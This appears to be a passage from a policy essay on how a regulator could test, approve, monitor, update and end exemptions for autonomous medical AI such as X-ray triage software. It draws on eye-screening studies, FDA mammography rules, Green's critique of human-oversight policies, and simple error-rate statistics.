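Outsiders can go further and run the test themselves. British researchers tested eye-screening systems on 1.2 million images from a National Health Service (NHS) programme in north-east London, without giving the systems the human grades. Digital Health's *AI testing platform removes commercial bias for NHS use* (2025) presents such testing as a way to remove bias from companies that want to sell their software. AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025) reports that the systems caught most medium- and high-risk disease and did about equally well across population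 groups. But only 8 of the 25 invited companies took part, and companies that doubted their product had good reason to decline.

Algorithms did less well in an older American comparison. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 military veterans. Their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

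For the X-ray application, the hospitals could test the software on their own archive of past scans whose outcomes they know. The company would never see these scans, and the regulator could reject any applicant that refused the test. This test is the best protection against an applicant who supplies all the evidence, although the archive is expensive to build and becomes less representative whenever the hospitals replace their X-ray machines.

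### What a clean record proves

Companies often report that their software has made no serious errors, but how much this proves depends on the number of cases. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of n cases in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n cases without a serious error, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

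Under Doctronic's agreement with Utah, review becomes lighter after 250 prescription renewals and again after 1,250. The table uses the same numbers for the X-ray software. A serious error there means clearing a scan that shows a serious problem.

| Scans without a serious error | Error rate could still be | Serious findings the software could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | All of them |
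| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 of every 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 of every 100 |

Only 1 scan in 100 shows anything serious, so software that called every scan normal would have an error rate of 1%. It could also make no errors on 250 scans, because there is an 8% chance that none of them contains a serious finding. To learn whether software catches disease, a regulator has to count sick patients instead of scans. The planners of the 2018 eye trial calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease. When too few enrolled, they recruited more people with high blood sugar, under a procedure they had written down beforehand.

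Requiring a perfect record creates the opposite problem, because it can reject software that is better than the radiologists. Software that missed 10 of every 100 serious findings would miss half as many as the radiologists do, yet it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 scans without a mistake. It is better to allow a set number of errors and require more scans. If one error is allowed, ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 4,750 scans instead of 3,000.

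The calculation also relies on someone noticing every mistake. If the software misses a faint tumour and the radiologist checking it does too, the mistake isn't counted. Since these radiologists miss 20 of every 100 serious findings, their checks alone would make the software look safer than it is.

### Why agreement cannot show that AI is better

Many reviews measure concordance, the share of cases in which the software and a reviewing expert reach the same decision. Hospitals can calculate it without waiting to learn what happened to the patients. But software that is better than its reviewers must sometimes be right when they are wrong, and each of those cases lowers its concordance.

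Suppose radiologists classify 90 of every 100 scans correctly as normal or abnormal. Software that classified all 100 correctly would agree with them on only 90, while software that copied their answers, mistakes included, would agree on all 100. A rule requiring 95% agreement, like the one in Utah's acne pilot, would reject the software that made no mistakes and approve the software that copied the radiologists.

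In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) finds the same confusion in a ruling by Wisconsin's highest court. As Green reads it, the court let judges use risk scores only if the scores did not change their decisions, but then the scores could not improve those decisions either.

Concordance does limit how far the software's accuracy can be from the reviewers'. When there are only two possible answers, the gap can be no larger than the share of cases on which they disagree. If they agree on 97 of every 100 scans and the radiologists get 90 right, the software gets between 87 and 93 right. So high agreement is fair evidence that the software is about as accurate as its reviewers, provided they judged each scan before seeing the software's answer. It also means that the software can't be much more accurate than they are.

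There are three ways to find out whether the software or the radiologist is right when they disagree. One is for the hospitals to wait a year after the scans, then check a cancer registry for patients whose scans had been called normal. This also reveals mistakes that the software and the radiologist both made, but it is slow, and some of the cancers will have grown since the scan.

A panel of specialists could also judge the answers without knowing which came from the software. Sending the panel only the scans on which the software and the radiologist disagreed saves a lot of work. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 1,000 scans, and the panel sides with the software on 20 and the radiologist on 10. The software got ten more scans right, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because 30 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. With 60 disagreements,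 a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would come up by chance less than 2% of the time. The panel should also read a random sample of the scans on which both agreed, because it would otherwise never see their shared mistakes.

The third is a randomised comparison, in which chance decides whether each scan goes through the new procedure or the old one. The hospitals then compare what happens to patients, including any benefit from getting a report sooner. This takes many scans because serious misses are rare. Radiologists who miss 20 of every 100 serious findings miss a serious finding in 2 of every 1,000 scans. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1 in 1,000 would need about 23,500 scans in each group. A single clinic could not run a trial that large, but the three hospitals could complete the scans in under ten months, plus the time needed for missed cancers to appear.

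### Who decides, and who gets a say

A licensing board, an AI office or a legislature could decide the X-ray application.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing board | Its members know the work, and it can discipline the doctors who take part | Its members may lose work to the product and may lack statistical training |
| AI office | It understands software and can compare many applications | Governments often create such offices to promote AI, and few of their staff are clinicians |
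| Legislature | It can weigh jobs, control and other public values | It is slow and has no time to study the evidence on each product |

The legislature could sensibly decide which kinds of decision are eligible for exemptions and how much risk is acceptable. The health regulator would then judge each application, with statisticians on its staff and advice from the licensing board. Which? (2025), a British consumer group, proposed a similar arrangement for the AI Growth Lab, with parliamentary scrutiny when rules change and a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts. The RSS would add people from industry and professional bodies, and wants the committee to be independent of technology companies and political ideology.

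Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Most of the research suggests that people can't reliably do what these documents expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance and shift blame onto junior staff. Green instead proposes a two-stage review that gives the public a larger role. First, the agency that wants to use an algorithm writes a report that justifies the algorithm and presents evidence that the planned human oversight works. Then the public, or a body accountable to it, must approve the report before the agency uses the algorithm.

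In the report, the agency has to justify using the algorithm in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, the algorithm can do most or all of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people decide unless careful research shows that the algorithm helps them. Sorting X-rays into normal and abnormal needs little discretion, so under this scheme the company's application depends on whether its algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests.

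If people will work alongside the algorithm, Green wants experiments before adoption, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how people respond to it, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

The demand for evidence about oversight is the most useful part of the proposal. If a regulator wanted, as a precaution, to make a radiologist glance at every report the software issued, Green's approach would first require evidence that such glances catch mistakes. If they don't, the rule wastes radiologists' time and falsely reassures patients. The plan for experiments with lay volunteers is harder to apply here, because volunteers can't read X-rays. Green also wrote for government agencies, so a private hospital would need a regulator to run the public stage.

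Green suggests two existing models for public approval. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting before deciding. US federal agencies must publish proposed regulations, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them. The mammography procedure is less open, because the FDA doesn't have to publish a notice until it has approved an alternative.

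Public comment would add some months to the X-ray application, and most comments would probably come from radiologists' societies and software companies. Responsible AI UK (2026), a research network, recommends panels of ordinary people, including those the system will affect. Radiologists have no special authority on how many needless follow-up scans are worth one earlier cancer diagnosis, so a panel can decide that question, though it can't check the application's statistics.

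### Case limits, patient choice and stopping

The software can first run in the background, sorting real scans while radiologists report all of them as before. At 60,000 scans a year, the hospitals would have 15,000 results in three months, including about 150 serious findings.

Once the software begins to issue reports, a cap on cases limits the harm it can do. If the evidence so far has ruled out an error rate above 0.1%, software capped at 10,000 scans will probably miss no more than about ten serious findings before the next review. Radiologists would miss about 20 in the same number of scans. The regulator could raise the cap as the evidence improves. A low cap costs the company money and leaves more patients waiting.

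Patients could be asked for consent before software reads their scans, given a right to refuse, or given no choice. Asking everyone for consent respects their wishes best, but it takes staff time, and those who agree may be younger or healthier, which would distort the results. A right to refuse takes less staff time, but it gives patients little real choice if refusing means a much longer wait, so the hospitals should have to report waiting times for patients who refuse and for those who don't.

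The regulator should also settle in advance who pays when the software misses a cancer. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR has accepted liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use the system, and calls this arrangement exceptional. A regulator could make the same arrangement a condition of any autonomous exemption.

A stopping rule specifies the result that ends or pauses the trial. For example, if the regulator will tolerate 1 serious miss per 1,000 scans, that would mean about five in a stage of 5,000.

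| Stop after | Chance of stopping software that is at the limit | Chance of stopping software that is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 8 misses | 13% | 78% |
| 10 misses | 3% | 54% |

Stopping after eight misses protects patients better but causes more false alarms. The regulator has to choose the stopping rule before the trial starts, because afterwards the company will argue that the eighth miss was a special case.

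Missed cancers take months to discover, so the hospitals also need faster signals. If the software suddenly clears 55% of scans instead of 40% in the week after a hospital installs a new X-ray machine, someone should switch it off and investigate. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a monitoring system that tracks equipment changes and daily performance at each site. If either moves outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every scan there. Vara also announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. It describes the certification as the first for any breast-screening AI. Each country still decides whether its screening programme may use the software. For an exemption, the regulator should set the limits itself and receive the alerts directly, because a company loses revenue every time its product stops.

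### Approving updates in advance

The company will want to change its software during the exemption. The strictest option is to approve one locked version and require a new application for each change. Under the mammography procedure, for example, anyone who wants to amend an alternative standard must apply again with data. This approach suits rules that seldom change, but with software it leaves patients exposed to a known fault while the agency reviews the fix. Letting the company update freely is quicker, but the software in use may then differ greatly from the version that passed the tests.

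A predetermined change control plan lies between these options. The company lists the changes it expects to make, the test each must pass and the risks, and the regulator approves the list together with the product. The company can then make a listed change without a new application if the change passes its test. US law has let the FDA approve such plans for medical devices since the end of 2022.

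The plan for the X-ray software might let the company make the software more cautious, or use it with a new brand of X-ray machine after testing it on 1,000 images from those machines. The company would need a new application to let the software clear a larger share of scans or read children's scans. The plan has to forbid some changes explicitly, or the company will be tempted to read it broadly.

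The history of IDx-DR shows how regulators judge updates without such a plan. Innolitics' *K213037*, a copy of an FDA record, describes how the FDA cleared a new version in 2022 after the company ran it on the images from the 2018 trial. Sensitivity and specificity were about the same as before, at 87.7% and 90.1%. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the company ran with patients in eight practices when it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image of each eye. Treating the two changes differently was sensible, because old images can't show how software will handle pictures from a different camera.

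If old test data is reused, a company can keep testing new versions until one passes by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tries ten has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The hospitals or the regulator should therefore hold the test images and record every attempt.

After an update, the hospitals can check whether the software's record still counts by running the new version on all the scans that the old one handled. If the two versions differ on only 20 of 3,000 scans, specialists can look at those 20, and the rest of the record carries over. If they differ on 600, the update is in effect a new product, and the company should start again.

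### Appeal and publication

A company whose application is refused should receive written reasons and be able to ask officials who did not make the decision to reconsider it. After that it could go to court, but judges are poorly placed to reassess a trial, so they should mainly check whether the regulator followed its own procedure and applied its own pass marks. Patients and doctors should also be able to challenge an approval. These challenges would cause delay, which a competitor or a radiologists' society could exploit, so the software could stay in use under its cap while a challenge proceeds.

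An order to stop, by contrast, should take effect before any appeal. When the FDA finds an imminent health hazard, it can withdraw an alternative mammography standard as soon as it notifies the applicant. In urgent cases it can also suspend a clinic's certificate and hold the hearing afterwards, within 60 days. A false alarm would lose the X-ray company some revenue, but that harm is much smaller than the harm to patients whose tumours the software had missed.

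Publication lets others check the regulator's work. Under the mammography rules, the public can see applications and correspondence, except for patients' identities and confidential commercial information. The FDA's *Alternative Standards (MQSA)* lists approved alternatives by number. An AI regulator should also publish the pass marks before the results come in. It should publish refusals too, so that a company can't take a rejected product to another state unnoticed. Which? wants a rigorous but accessible report, free to read, at the end of each trial.

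Some companies will not take part if they expect bad results to become public, but secrecy does more harm. In the American test of seven eye-screening algorithms, the researchers did not name the products, so a clinic could not tell the best from the worst.

### Expiry

An exemption can end on a fixed date, continue if the company proves its case again, or become permanent. The FDA set no time limit on at least one alternative mammography standard, *Alternative Standard #24*, which concerns a quality control manual and has been in force since July 2018. Open-ended approval is reasonable for a manual that rarely changes, but software changes often, as do the patients, the machines and the skill of the radiologists the regulator compared it with.

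An exemption has to last long enough for its effects on patients to be known. If missed cancers take a year to appear, a 12-month exemption ends before anyone knows what happened to the patients from its later months. For the X-ray software, a two-year term with a decision on renewal after 20 months would provide full follow-up on the first eight months, or about 40,000 scans. It would also give the hospitals four months to arrange for radiologists to take the work back. Otherwise, the regulator might renew the exemption simply because the hospitals could no longer manage without it.

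The RSS and Which? both advised against the UK government's plan for a quick route from a successful trial to permanent change. The RSS thinks a pilot should inform a change in the law, which should then go through the same consultation and scrutiny as any other. Responsible AI UK says that researchers have criticised regulatory experiments for using loose methods, being poorly evaluated and ending too early. It also warns of "risk washing", in which companies present their place in a sandbox as a sign that their product is safe.

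For the X-ray software, the normal legislative process might take another two years. The regulator can avoid a gap by renewing the exemption in the meantime, provided the company keeps passing the same tests. This makes a shortcut much less urgent. Renewal also leaves the decision about a general rule, which would cover every hospital and every rival product, to people who did not run the trial.
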